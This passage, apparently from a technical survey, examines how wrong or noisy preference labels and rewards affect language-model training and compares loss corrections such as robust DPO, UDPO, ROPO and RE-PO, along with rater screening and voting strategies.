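Flipping 40% of the labels lowered performance by less than 5 points on either dataset. In the experiments by Xia and colleagues described earlier, about a third of the labels were wrong, and performance fell by 12 to 15 points.

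These win rates use different baselines. Gao and colleagues compared each model with its version from before preference training, so 50% means that the training produced no improvement. Nishimori and colleagues compared theirs with fixed reference answers, so the win rate also depends on how good the model was before DPO. Losing 5 points to flipped labels would be minor if DPO had raised the win rate by 25 points, but it would erase most of the benefit if DPO had raised it by 6.

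"0% flipped" doesn't mean free of errors, either. Im and Li cite an estimate that 25% to 30% of the labels in the Anthropic dataset were wrong to begin with. Independent flips combine by multiplying their factors:

$$1 - 2\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = (1-2\varepsilon_{\text{original}})(1-2\varepsilon_{\text{added}})$$

If a random 25% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 40% of all the labels at random makes 45% of them wrong. The model's small loss is then quite surprising, even if its high win rate was largely due to earlier training.

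### Training that tolerated heavy noise

Some of the strongest evidence of tolerance comes from mathematics, where a program can check each answer and researchers know which rewards are wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 57,000 problems. For a random share of the problems, they reversed the reward for every answer the model gave, so wrong answers earned a point and right ones earned nothing.

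With 40% of the rewards reversed, accuracy on the standard MATH-500 test rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Training collapsed when half the rewards were reversed. A second model from the same family tolerated noise about as well, but Llama-3.1-8B tolerated it poorly and learned less even with correct rewards.

Lv and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them still encourages good habits. To test this, they ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model kept revisiting its own reasoning until it ran out of space. A reward unrelated to correctness could therefore produce most of the improvement, at least for a while, so the model must already have known how to solve many of the problems.

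They also tried open-ended requests, using three reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate on Nvidia's HelpSteer3 preference data. The assistant trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, while the 65% model gave clearly worse results. Because the test had only 200 prompts, the 4% has a margin of error of up to about 14 points either way, so the result doesn't establish that the extra 10 points of reward model accuracy had no benefit.

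Another project went further. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post by one of its contributors, lists the gains of Qwen 2.5 Math 7B on MATH-500 under various rewards:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 24.6 points |
| An answer matching an incorrect label | 21.2 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 19.8 points |
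| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 15.8 points |

These results seem to make correct labels almost irrelevant.

### The replies

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined the supposedly incorrect labels and found that many were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the right answer in a different format. They removed 16.4% of the data and trained the same Qwen model again on 12,769 problems whose labels they believed were all wrong.

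With wrong labels, the model's accuracy was 9% lower on MATH-500 than with clean labels, and 8.5% to 10% lower on other tests. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Training with random whole numbers as the answer key made the model worse than it had been before training.

The word "destructive" in the title fits moderate noise less well. Accuracy fell by only 1.5% when a tenth of the labels were wrong, and by a little over 3% on MATH-500 when half were wrong, even with algorithms meant to cope with noise. However, training on only wrong labels lowered accuracy by just 9%, so having half the labels wrong removed about a third of what correct labels could contribute.

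*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation for the gains, which is that Qwen may have seen the MATH-500 problems during its original training on text. It tested this with newly generated calculations that the model can't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on them. Random and incorrect rewards brought little or no lasting improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall familiar problems without teaching it to solve new ones.

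Zhu and Kang found a related effect. The model trained on wrong labels beat the original model when each had one attempt at a problem, but solved up to 6.1% fewer problems when each had several. It had become better at producing answers it could already produce sometimes, but the range of problems it could solve had narrowed.

### Why the results differ

A wrong answer key does less harm than a reversed preference label. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12 but the key gives 15. If the model answers 12, 14 and 9 on three attempts, none of them earns a reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that Zhu and Kang used, relies on differences in reward between answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from these three. The wrong key encourages a mistake only if the model happens to answer 15, whereas a reversed preference label always favours the worse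 answer of the pair. A dataset with 100% wrong keys is therefore much less harmful than one with 100% reversed preference labels, which would teach the model the opposite of what raters wanted.

*Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, examines when noisy rewards only slow learning and when they reverse it. For simple flips, the condition is the same as for preference labels. If the flip rate is ε, right answers earn a reward with probability 1 − ε and wrong ones with probability ε, so the difference is again 1 − 2ε. Learning slows as the flip rate approaches 50% and reverses above it. This is consistent with the results of Lv and colleagues at 40% and 50%, and with the collapse under fully reversed rewards.

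The effect of wrong labels also depends on what the model can already do. If it can solve a problem but rarely uses the right method or format, even a poor reward can make good answers more common. The same may be true of an assistant's tone, because a language model can usually write a warm answer before anyone trains it to. A poor reward is less likely to help when the model must learn something new from the labels, such as which of two medical claims is correct.

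Some errors are also more likely to cancel out than others. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, so an error in the reward for one answer may not recur with the next. *Noise-corrected GRPO* gives a theoretical argument that methods which compare groups of answers dampen such individual errors. A preference dataset is fixed, so a wrong label is repeated on every pass, and a reward model trained on it can carry the error into every score it gives to similar answers.

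Zhu and Kang make a similar objection to the evidence from random flips, because mistakes in a real answer key usually depend on the question. The incorrect labels in their main dataset were Qwen's earlier mistakes, which the model was likely to repeat. It therefore earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on clean ones, and it explored fewer alternatives. In preference training, an AI judge that prefers answers from models similar to itself could likewise reinforce habits the trained model already has.

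The researchers also tested real human errors. They checked a random sample of 600 examples from a widely used dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them (62%). Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones. Randomly reversing 62% of the labels in a preference dataset would teach a model to prefer the worse responses. These errors did less harm, probably because a faulty reference query more often leaves a correct answer unrewarded than causes a particular mistake to be rewarded.

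## Can a training method tolerate wrong labels?

Developers can rarely check every label, so researchers have changed the training loss to make wrong labels less harmful. Each change depends on an assumption about how the errors arise.

Most of the formulas use the lead $m$, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. DPO uses its implicit scores here. The plain loss for one label is $L(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$. If the label were reversed, the loss would be $L(-m)$, which equals $L(m) + m$.

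### Label smoothing

Under the plain loss, every label counts as certain, so the loss on a pair keeps falling as the lead grows. Label smoothing instead counts a label as right with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m) = L(m) + \varepsilon m$$

The extra term grows with the model's lead. The total loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$, which gives a lead of $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With ε = 0.1, that is ln 9, or about 2.2 points. Above that, training on the label reduces the lead. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) credits the DPO version, known as conservative DPO, to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell.

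Smoothing limits the damage when a model memorises wrong labels. A model that fits a wrong label exactly will favour the worse answer by 2.2 points, whereas under the plain loss that margin could keep growing.

However, smoothing adds to the effect of random flips rather than undoing it. In the earlier example, a fault that reverses 20% of the labels leaves 73% of them in favour of the warm answer and shrinks its lead from 2 points to 0.99. Smoothing with ε = 0.2 then lowers the target share to 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 64%, and the lead to 0.56.

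### Correcting the loss on average

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it, in a method they call robust DPO:

$$L_{\text{robust}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = L(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

To see why this is right on average, let $m$ be the lead of the answer that the rater really chose. The record is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability ε, so the average loss is

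$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(m) - \varepsilon L(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(-m) - \varepsilon L(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = L(m)$$

The two terms in $L(-m)$ cancel. What remains is $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$ times $L(m)$, and that factor equals $1-2\varepsilon$.

Suppose a rater chose the warm answer, the model currently gives it a 2-point lead, and the fault reverses 20% of records. The three losses are then:

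| Loss | Record favours warm (80% chance) | Record favours blunt (20% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.53 |
| Smoothed | 0.53 | 1.73 | 0.77 |
| Corrected | −0.54 | 2.79 | 0.13 |

The corrected average of 0.13 equals the plain loss on the rater's real choice. But the individual values are further apart, so estimating the average takes more labels. Their standard deviation is $|m|\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which here is 1.3 at a flip rate of 20%, 4.9 at 40% and 50 at 49%. A developer can keep the spread bounded by dropping the division by $1-2\varepsilon$, which doesn't move the minimum. However, the average loss then shrinks towards zero as $\varepsilon$ nears one half.

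Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as plain DPO does on clean data. The factor is the same without the correction, so the correction restores the size of the lead but doesn't recover the lost information.

The developer also has to supply ε, and a wrong value distorts the learned lead. In the example with a true lead of 2 points and 20% flips, setting ε to 0.2 gives the right lead, while 0.1 gives a lead of only 1.3 points. Setting it to 0.3 gives no finite lead, because the loss keeps falling as the lead grows.

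The right value for ε isn't obvious. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for inconsistent choices between close answers, so ε should cover only the errors that occur no matter how clearly the two answers differ. That rate may be low. Meta's safety reward model for Llama 2 matched 94.3% of the labels on pairs where raters saw a significant difference, so random flips could account for only about 6% of those labels.

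Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows ε, the rate at which labels are randomly flipped, but in practice they tune it. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 worked best. That is well below the estimate cited by Im and Li, that 25% to 30% of those labels are wrong. Perhaps most of the errors aren't random flips, or perhaps ε works partly as a general training setting, whose best value needn't match the error rate.

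### Symmetric losses

A different approach needs no estimate of ε. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if its values for a label and for the reversed label always add up to the same constant:

$$\ell(m) + \ell(-m) = K$$

With random flips, the average loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon K$$

Suppose a loss's values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant. If the share of wrong labels, ε, is below one half, the expected loss on noisy labels is then the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the same model minimises both. The plain loss fails this condition, because its two values add up to 1.39 at a lead of zero and 4.04 at a lead of 4. The simplest smooth loss that meets it is the sigmoid loss, $\ell(m) = \sigma(-m)$, which never exceeds 1 however badly a label contradicts the model.

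Nishimori and colleagues proved that symmetric losses rank answers correctly even when some preference labels are randomly flipped. But these losses cannot recover how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. If 60% of raters prefer the warm answer, the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, is lowest when the model is certain that answer is better, just as it would be if 99% preferred it. Only the reference model and the end of training limit how strongly the model favors that answer.

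The sigmoid loss also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, even when those labels are correct. If the model wrongly favours an answer by 6 points, a correct label has a weight of only 0.002, compared with almost 1 in plain DPO. Training is therefore slow to correct strong but mistaken preferences in the model.

Nishimori and colleagues extend their proof to one-sided errors, where labels in favour of one answer flip more often than labels in favour of the other. The proof works for a rater who favours whichever answer comes first, if the order is random. They also give the example of a rater who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's regardless of quality, but the argument is weaker there. Suppose 45% of unbiased raters would prefer GPT-4's answer, and 40% of the labels against it flip. Then 67% of the recorded labels favour it (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4), and a symmetric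 loss will rank it first. Shuffling the order doesn't help, because the bias depends on which model wrote the answer.

In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) combine the plain and sigmoid losses in a ratio of 1 to 14. During training, they also discard the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. The model then writes new answers to the discarded prompts, and they add pairs in which the original answer is preferred to the new one. They keep some of the plain loss partly because it produces less extreme probabilities, which "could potentially avoid discrimination against minorities".

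### Modelling the errors

Another family of methods includes the chance of an error in the model of how labels arise. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss called UDPO:

$$L_{\text{UDPO}}(m) = -\log\frac{e^m + a}{e^m + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Apart from a constant, this equals $-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$, the negative log of the probability of the recorded label, allowing for flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had written down this expression in 2024 and rejected it as biased. Both descriptions are correct because they use "biased" in different senses. The average UDPO loss differs from the clean loss, but with enough data both are lowest at the same lead. The average robust DPO loss equals the clean loss at every lead.

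The table below applies each method to the running example, with a true lead of 2 points and 20% of labels flipped. The weights measure how strongly one label pushes the model towards the recorded choice when the model's lead is 2 points. A negative weight means the label pushes the model away from that choice. The last column gives the lead that each loss would produce with unlimited data.

| Loss | Weight of a label for warm | Weight of a label for blunt | Final lead |
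|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Robust DPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | 2.00 |
| Sigmoid | 0.10 | 0.10 | no limit |
| ROPO's mixed loss | 0.40 | 0.59 | 3.2 |
| UDPO | 0.09 | 0.23 | 2.00 |

Robust DPO and UDPO train towards the same lead but weight labels differently during training. Robust DPO gives a surprising label more weight than plain DPO does, and it gives even an unsurprising one a weight of at least $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.33 here. UDPO gives almost no weight to a label that contradicts the model strongly enough. UDPO should therefore be safer when a model is large enough to memorise individual errors, but like the sigmoid loss it is slow to correct a model that is firmly wrong.

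Wang, Liu and colleagues say that a developer who uses UDPO needs only an upper limit on the error rate. This follows from their assumption that every rater would choose the same answer if nobody made mistakes. Under that assumption, the model should favor that answer as strongly as possible, so overestimating the error rate still gives the right result. If raters would disagree even without mistakes, overestimating it makes the model too certain.

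### Estimating the reliability of each rater

Some raters are more careful than others, and a single flip rate for the whole dataset ignores this difference. RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses the same probability model as UDPO but gives each rater a separate reliability $\eta$, the chance that the rater's recorded label is right. It estimates these reliabilities by expectation-maximisation while it trains the assistant.

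The first step estimates how likely each label is to be correct. If the current model gives the recorded choice a probability $p$, the estimate is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose the model gives the warm answer an 88% chance of being preferred. If a rater with a reliability of 0.8 chooses the blunt answer, $w$ is 0.35. If the rater's reliability is 0.95, $w$ is 0.72, so the same choice counts for much more.

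The second step trains the model with $w$ as the label, using the loss $-w\log p - (1-w)\log(1-p)$. It then sets each rater's reliability to the average $w$ across that rater's labels, and the cycle repeats. In practice, Cao and colleagues update the model and the reliabilities after every small batch of data. Early in training, when $p$ is near one half, $w$ is close to the rater's reliability and the method acts like label smoothing.

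Cao and colleagues proved that the procedure finds the true reliabilities, but only if the model already predicts raters' true preferences perfectly. In real training, the model and the reliabilities have to improve together, and both can go wrong because the recorded labels would be exactly as probable if every score were reversed and every reliability $\eta$ became $1-\eta$. RE-PO avoids this outcome by starting every rater at a reliability of at least 0.5, which in effect assumes that the majority is right.

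*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) also estimates raters' reliability and infers a correct label for each pair. It then gives more weight to pairs on which raters agree. If most disagreement comes from differing tastes and unclear prompts, as Zhang and colleagues found, this weighting mainly reduces what the assistant learns about style and refusals. On those questions, the assistant stays closer to the reference model's existing tendencies.

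### Errors that depend on the pair

Raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for example when both answers are long and technical. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, separate two stages. The rater first forms a preference, which follows the Bradley–Terry model, and outside factors may then reverse it. If $p$ is the share of raters whose real preference is the warm answer, the recorded share is

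$$q = \big(1-\varepsilon(x, A, B)\big)\,p + \varepsilon(x, A, B)\,(1-p)$$

The chance that a label is flipped now depends on the prompt and the two answers. The algorithm learns this chance from features relevant to how people judge a pair of answers, and alternates between updating the flip rates and updating the assistant.

Letting the chance of a flipped label vary from pair to pair is more realistic than assuming a constant rate, but it makes the rate harder to estimate. If the rate can vary freely, the labels alone are not enough to tell a mild preference from a strong one with some labels flipped. The estimate then depends on which features the developer allows to explain errors. If answer length is one of them, the method may treat some real preferences for detail as mistakes.

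Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that UDPO also handles error rates that vary between pairs, as long as its upper limit on the error rate is at least as high as the rate for the worst pair. Their proof requires an error rate below one half on every pair, a condition that pairs containing confidently stated falsehoods may break.

### Soft labels for reward models

Reward models can also learn from graded labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with the examples in a different order. They averaged the ten models' leads for the chosen answer to get a preference strength $\hat\mu$, then trained a new reward model on the soft label $\alpha = \sigma(\hat\mu)$:

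$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\alpha\,\log p - (1-\alpha)\log(1-p)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the probability that the new model gives to the chosen answer. The method assumes that the ten models are right more often than the labels they dispute. Three of the paper's examples show what it does:

| Request | Chosen answer | Strength | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently | "That's a tough one." | −5.86 | 0.003 |
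| Help with a running routine | Asks what kind of running | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | 9.16 | 0.9999 |

The rejected answer to the first request gave several study tips, so the soft label nearly reverses the rater's choice. Both answers to the second request contained similar questions, and the new model learns to score the two answers equally.

The ten models favoured the rejected answer in about 25% of the pairs they had trained on, so they evidently had not memorised most of the labels for those pairs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues then had GPT-4 judge a separate set of pairs, which they sorted by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4's judgements matched the original labels on 95.6% of the strongest group, 54.4% of the group nearest zero and 16.4% of the lowest group.

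These figures show that preference strength predicts which labels GPT-4 will reject. They are weaker evidence that those labels are wrong, because reward models and GPT-4 may share tastes that some raters don't, such as a liking for long answers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also found that a reward model trained only on the fifth of pairs with the lowest preference strength did worse than chance on new pairs. This would be expected even if those labels came from a minority with different tastes, because the researchers had selected pairs that contradict the general pattern, and a model trained only on such pairs will predict the opposite of that pattern.

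*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a reward model's scores instead of hard labels to train the assistant. It reports results similar to DPO's on unbiased data and significantly better ones on biased data. Most of the other experiments do not test systematic errors such as this bias. The approach can only help if the reward model has not learned the same bias.

### Head-to-head results

Robust DPO has done best in conditions that suit it exactly. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained gpt2-large, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels for 10,000 pairs and later scored the trained models' reviews. The researchers removed close pairs, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and gave robust DPO the true flip rate. Robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as plain DPO trained on clean labels. Plain DPO averaged 0.88 on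 the flipped labels, and conservative DPO averaged 0.83.

Smoothing did better when the researchers trained a reward model on the flipped labels and then used reinforcement learning. The average score was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the correction.

They also trained on Anthropic's data without flipping any labels, and measured how much each method raised the starting model's win rate. For Llama-2-7B, the gain was 45.8% with plain DPO, 39.2% with conservative DPO and 51.2% with robust DPO.

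Later comparisons are less consistent. The table gives win rates without added flips and with 40% of the labels flipped. Reference answers and AI judges differ between studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model and data | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Anthropic (Nishimori and colleagues) | 84.5 → 79.6 | 84.3 → 79.7 | 84.4 → 79.7 | 85.8 → 82.1 |
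| Llama-3.2-3B, Anthropic (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 85.4 → 69.8 | 85.3 → 70.9 | 88.0 → 84.4 | 90.8 → 85.6 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, Anthropic (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 75.4 → 58.2 | 72.8 → 59.3 | 78.8 → 68.1 | 83.4 → 73.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback (Nishimori and colleagues) | 60.3 → 55.5 | 60.2 → 54.4 | 60.4 → 55.2 | 63.3 → 60.7 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback (Liang and colleagues) | 90.6 → 82.7 | 76.3 → 58.9 | 87.0 → 83.2 | 91.1 → 87.7 |
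| Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries (Liang and colleagues) | 63.0 → 49.6 | 59.4 → 49.4 | 62.4 → 52.6 | 79.0 → 75.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Reddit summaries (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 72.2 → 56.1 | 69.6 → 57.0 | 85.9 → 77.3 | 86.3 → 77.2 |

The last column refers to the sigmoid loss in Nishimori and colleagues, UDPO in Wang, Liu and colleagues, and the full ROPO method in Liang and colleagues.

Conservative DPO rarely beats plain DPO by more than a point, and sometimes does much worse. This is consistent with the math, since flipped labels already shrink the margin between preferred and rejected responses, and smoothing shrinks it further.

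Robust DPO is harder to judge. Two studies compared it with plain DPO on Anthropic's data with 40% flips, using Llama models of the same size. It won by 14.6 points in the study by Nishimori and colleagues, who gave it the true rate of added flips but kept $\beta$ at 0.1 for every method. It won by 0.1 points in the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, who searched for the best setting for each method. Robust DPO mostly enlarges the leads that a model learns, so its benefit may depend on whether the other settings had made those leads too small. If so, a developer might get much of the same benefit from plain DPO with a lower $\beta$.

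Each method did best or close to it in its own study, but that doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from tolerating errors. If a method tolerates errors well, its advantage over plain DPO should grow as the researchers flip more labels, and it does in every row of the table. UDPO's advantage on Anthropic's data with Llama rises from 5.4 to 15.8 points, and the sigmoid loss's from 1.3 to 2.5. But some advantages were already large before the researchers flipped any labels. On Reddit summaries, UDPO's lead was 14.1 points before the flips and 21.1 afterwards.

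Liang and colleagues attribute such early gains to errors already in the data. That may be partly true, but the methods also change how far the model moves from the reference model, which could raise the win rate even with perfect labels. On the same unaltered Reddit data, plain DPO scored 72.2%, UDPO 86.3%, and IPO, an alternative to DPO that aims for a fixed lead on every pair, 86.5%. IPO doesn't estimate the error rate, so most of the gain over DPO can't require modelling the errors.

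UDPO's advantage is also smaller against stronger methods. Across the tests on Llama-3.2-3B, UDPO averaged 85.9% and plain DPO 71.4%, but Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to pairs that fit the model badly, averaged 85.3%. On the two largest models that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested, each with 8 billion parameters, UDPO beat the best competing method by 1.6 and 2.3 points.

ROPO has several parts, and Liang and colleagues tested their effects separately on Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback. With 40% of the labels flipped, changing the loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Also discarding suspicious pairs raised it to 88.1%, and then adding new pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%. The new loss contributed about twice as much as discarding in this test, although Liang and colleagues call discarding the most effective part. With no added flips, the new loss alone did slightly worse than plain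 DPO, at 89.2% against 90.6%. That small difference is uncertain because the plain DPO figure came from another team's published model.

Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to DPO and three related methods, using Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. RE-PO raised win rates by up to 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge. They also report clear gains on MultiPref, the dataset with four labels per pair. The MultiPref result matters more for real use because the disagreement among its labels came from people.

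### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments flip labels at random and at the same rate everywhere, which is the assumption behind robust DPO, the sigmoid loss and UDPO. A good result therefore confirms the mathematics but is little evidence that the methods can handle a bias toward flattery or length. These corrections can make a systematic error worse. In the earlier example, extra length gives the warm answer an unjustified 0.3-point lead, which robust DPO or UDPO with ε = 0.2 would raise to 0.5.

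The language models in these comparisons have at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models can memorise individual labels more easily, which would make tolerant losses more valuable, but they also generalise better from the correct labels, which would make such losses less necessary. Results at this scale can't show which effect is stronger.

AI judges supplied nearly all the win rates. These judges tend to reward length, and a loss that produces larger leads can also make answers longer or more confident, so human judges may not have seen the same gains.

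Every method also needs a definition of error, and most treat a minority view as an error. Suppose 73 of 100 raters firmly prefer the warm answer, 27 prefer the blunt one just as firmly, and nobody makes a mistake. Plain DPO learns a 1-point lead for the warm answer. If the developer assumes 20% of labels are flipped, robust DPO and UDPO learn a 2-point lead. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, this raises the odds of a warm answer from 2.7:1 to 7.6:1. If the developer assumes 30%, the lead has no limit.

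RE-PO can go further and reverse the 27 raters' votes. If they disagree with the majority on nearly every pair, their estimated reliability will approach zero. Once it falls below one half, the method treats each of their votes for a blunt answer as evidence for the warm one. In a dataset that mixes questions of tone and fact, they would agree with the majority about facts and keep a higher reliability, perhaps 0.8. Their votes on tone would still lose most of their weight. When the model favours the warm answer by 2 points, a vote for the blunt one has a weight of 0.88 in plain DPO, but only 0.23 in RE-PO at a reliability of 0.8.

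A single AI judge would probably miss this harm. If the judge also prefers warm answers, the win rate goes up as the minority's preference disappears from the model.

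## Can bad labels be prevented, found and repaired?

Changing the loss leaves the wrong labels in the dataset. Developers can also try to prevent errors while raters are working, or search the finished dataset for suspect labels and remove or correct them.

### Designing the rating task

Raters need to know what they are judging, so a developer and its data vendor normally agree on detailed instructions for each task. Outsiders rarely see these instructions. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, which included pages of guidance on ranking answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. It later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy.

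Nvidia's datasets show how screening has changed since then. For HelpSteer (2023), about 200 people in the United States rated answers, and at least two reviewers checked each annotation. Raters first had to pass a training course and trial assignments. For the 2025 dataset HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. Raters could search the internet but not use AI tools, and they had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words.

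*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such support helps. The same raters labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set. The scores are averages over several reward-model tests.

| What raters had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
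| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also a strict procedure, a search engine and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Before this experiment, models trained on the three sets had scored within 0.6 points of one another. The 0.4-point gain from unaided raters could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is probably real. Raters had to look up factual claims and have an AI assistant run any code, then make the final decision themselves. This is more open than contractors secretly pasting answers into a chatbot, but the AI-written notes could still shift human labels towards those an AI model would give.

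The options given to raters also affect label quality. Without a tie option, a rater who sees no difference has to pick at random. HelpSteer3's raters had no tie button, but they could mark neither answer as valid, and Nvidia dropped any pair that received such a vote. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. But a tie option also gives raters an easy way to avoid hard comparisons.

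A scale from "slightly better" to "much better" records how strongly a rater prefers a response, but people use scales differently, so one person's "much better" may not mean the same as another's. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore compares the strength of preferences only within groups of comparable labels, such as those from one rater.

Showing raters some pairs twice without telling them can expose careless raters, but only if enough pairs are repeated. Suppose a rater labels 400 pairs and sees 20 of them (5%) again. A careful rater who errs 20% of the time will repeat about 68% of their choices, while a rater who clicks at random will repeat 50%. If passing requires 12 matches out of 20, the random rater passes a quarter of the time and the careful rater fails about one time in six. Twenty hidden questions with known answers separate the two better. With a pass mark of 14, the random rater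 passes 6% of the time and the careful rater fails 9%. Such questions work only where somebody has already established the right answer, so they can't test judgements of tone.

### Three labels on one pair, or one label on three?

A developer with a fixed budget can collect several labels per pair or spread them over more pairs. Suppose every rater independently picks the worse answer 20% of the time. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them err:

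$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

Voting halves the error rate but triples the labelling cost. By the earlier formula for random errors, $n$ labelled pairs with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ are worth roughly $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ error-free pairs.

| Use of 30,000 labels | Pairs | Error rate | Worth in error-free pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 30,000 | 20% | 10,800 |
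| Three labels per pair | 10,000 | 10.4% | 6,300 |
| A third label only if the first two disagree | 12,900 | 10.4% | 8,100 |

Labeling more pairs once each is clearly better than collecting three votes on each of fewer pairs. Voting uses three times as many labels per pair but makes each pair only 1.7 times as useful here, and never more than 2.25 times as useful even with noisier raters.

The table assumes that new pairs cost nothing. If producing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times the price of one label, for example because an expert has to write the prompt, it is better to buy three labels per pair. This may also be better if the model memorises individual labels instead of averaging over similar pairs. Neither plan helps with errors that raters share.

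Test sets differ because each label counts directly towards a model's score. If 20% of labels are wrong, a perfect reward model would score 80% against single labels, 89.6% against the majority vote of three labels and 94.2% against the majority vote of five.

Safety verdicts need several people, since a correct label on one answer doesn't make up for missing a dangerous instruction in another. If three reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous answers, their mistakes are independent, and one objection is enough to reject an answer, only 0.8% of dangerous answers get through. But if each reviewer also wrongly objects to 20% of safe answers, the rule rejects 49% of them.

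Detecting disagreement takes several labels per pair, so a sensible compromise is to collect one label for most training pairs and several for a random sample.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

A simple majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for weighting votes without knowing any of the right answers, and illustrated it with doctors' assessments of patients.

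For preference labels, the method gives each rater $j$ two rates. One, $a_j$, is the chance of choosing the first answer when it is better, and the other, $b_j$, is the chance of choosing it when it is worse. Estimation starts from the majority choice on each pair and repeats two steps:

1. Estimate each rater's $a_j$ and $b_j$ by comparing their choices with the current best guesses.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that the first answer is better in each pair.

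In step 2, a vote for the first answer multiplies the odds in its favour by $a_j/b_j$, and a vote for the second multiplies them by $(1-a_j)/(1-b_j)$. Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time choose the warm answer to the panicking user, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses the blunt one. If both answers started out equally likely to be better, the odds for the warm answer are

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.25$$

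The warm answer has only a 20% chance of being better, despite winning the vote two to one.

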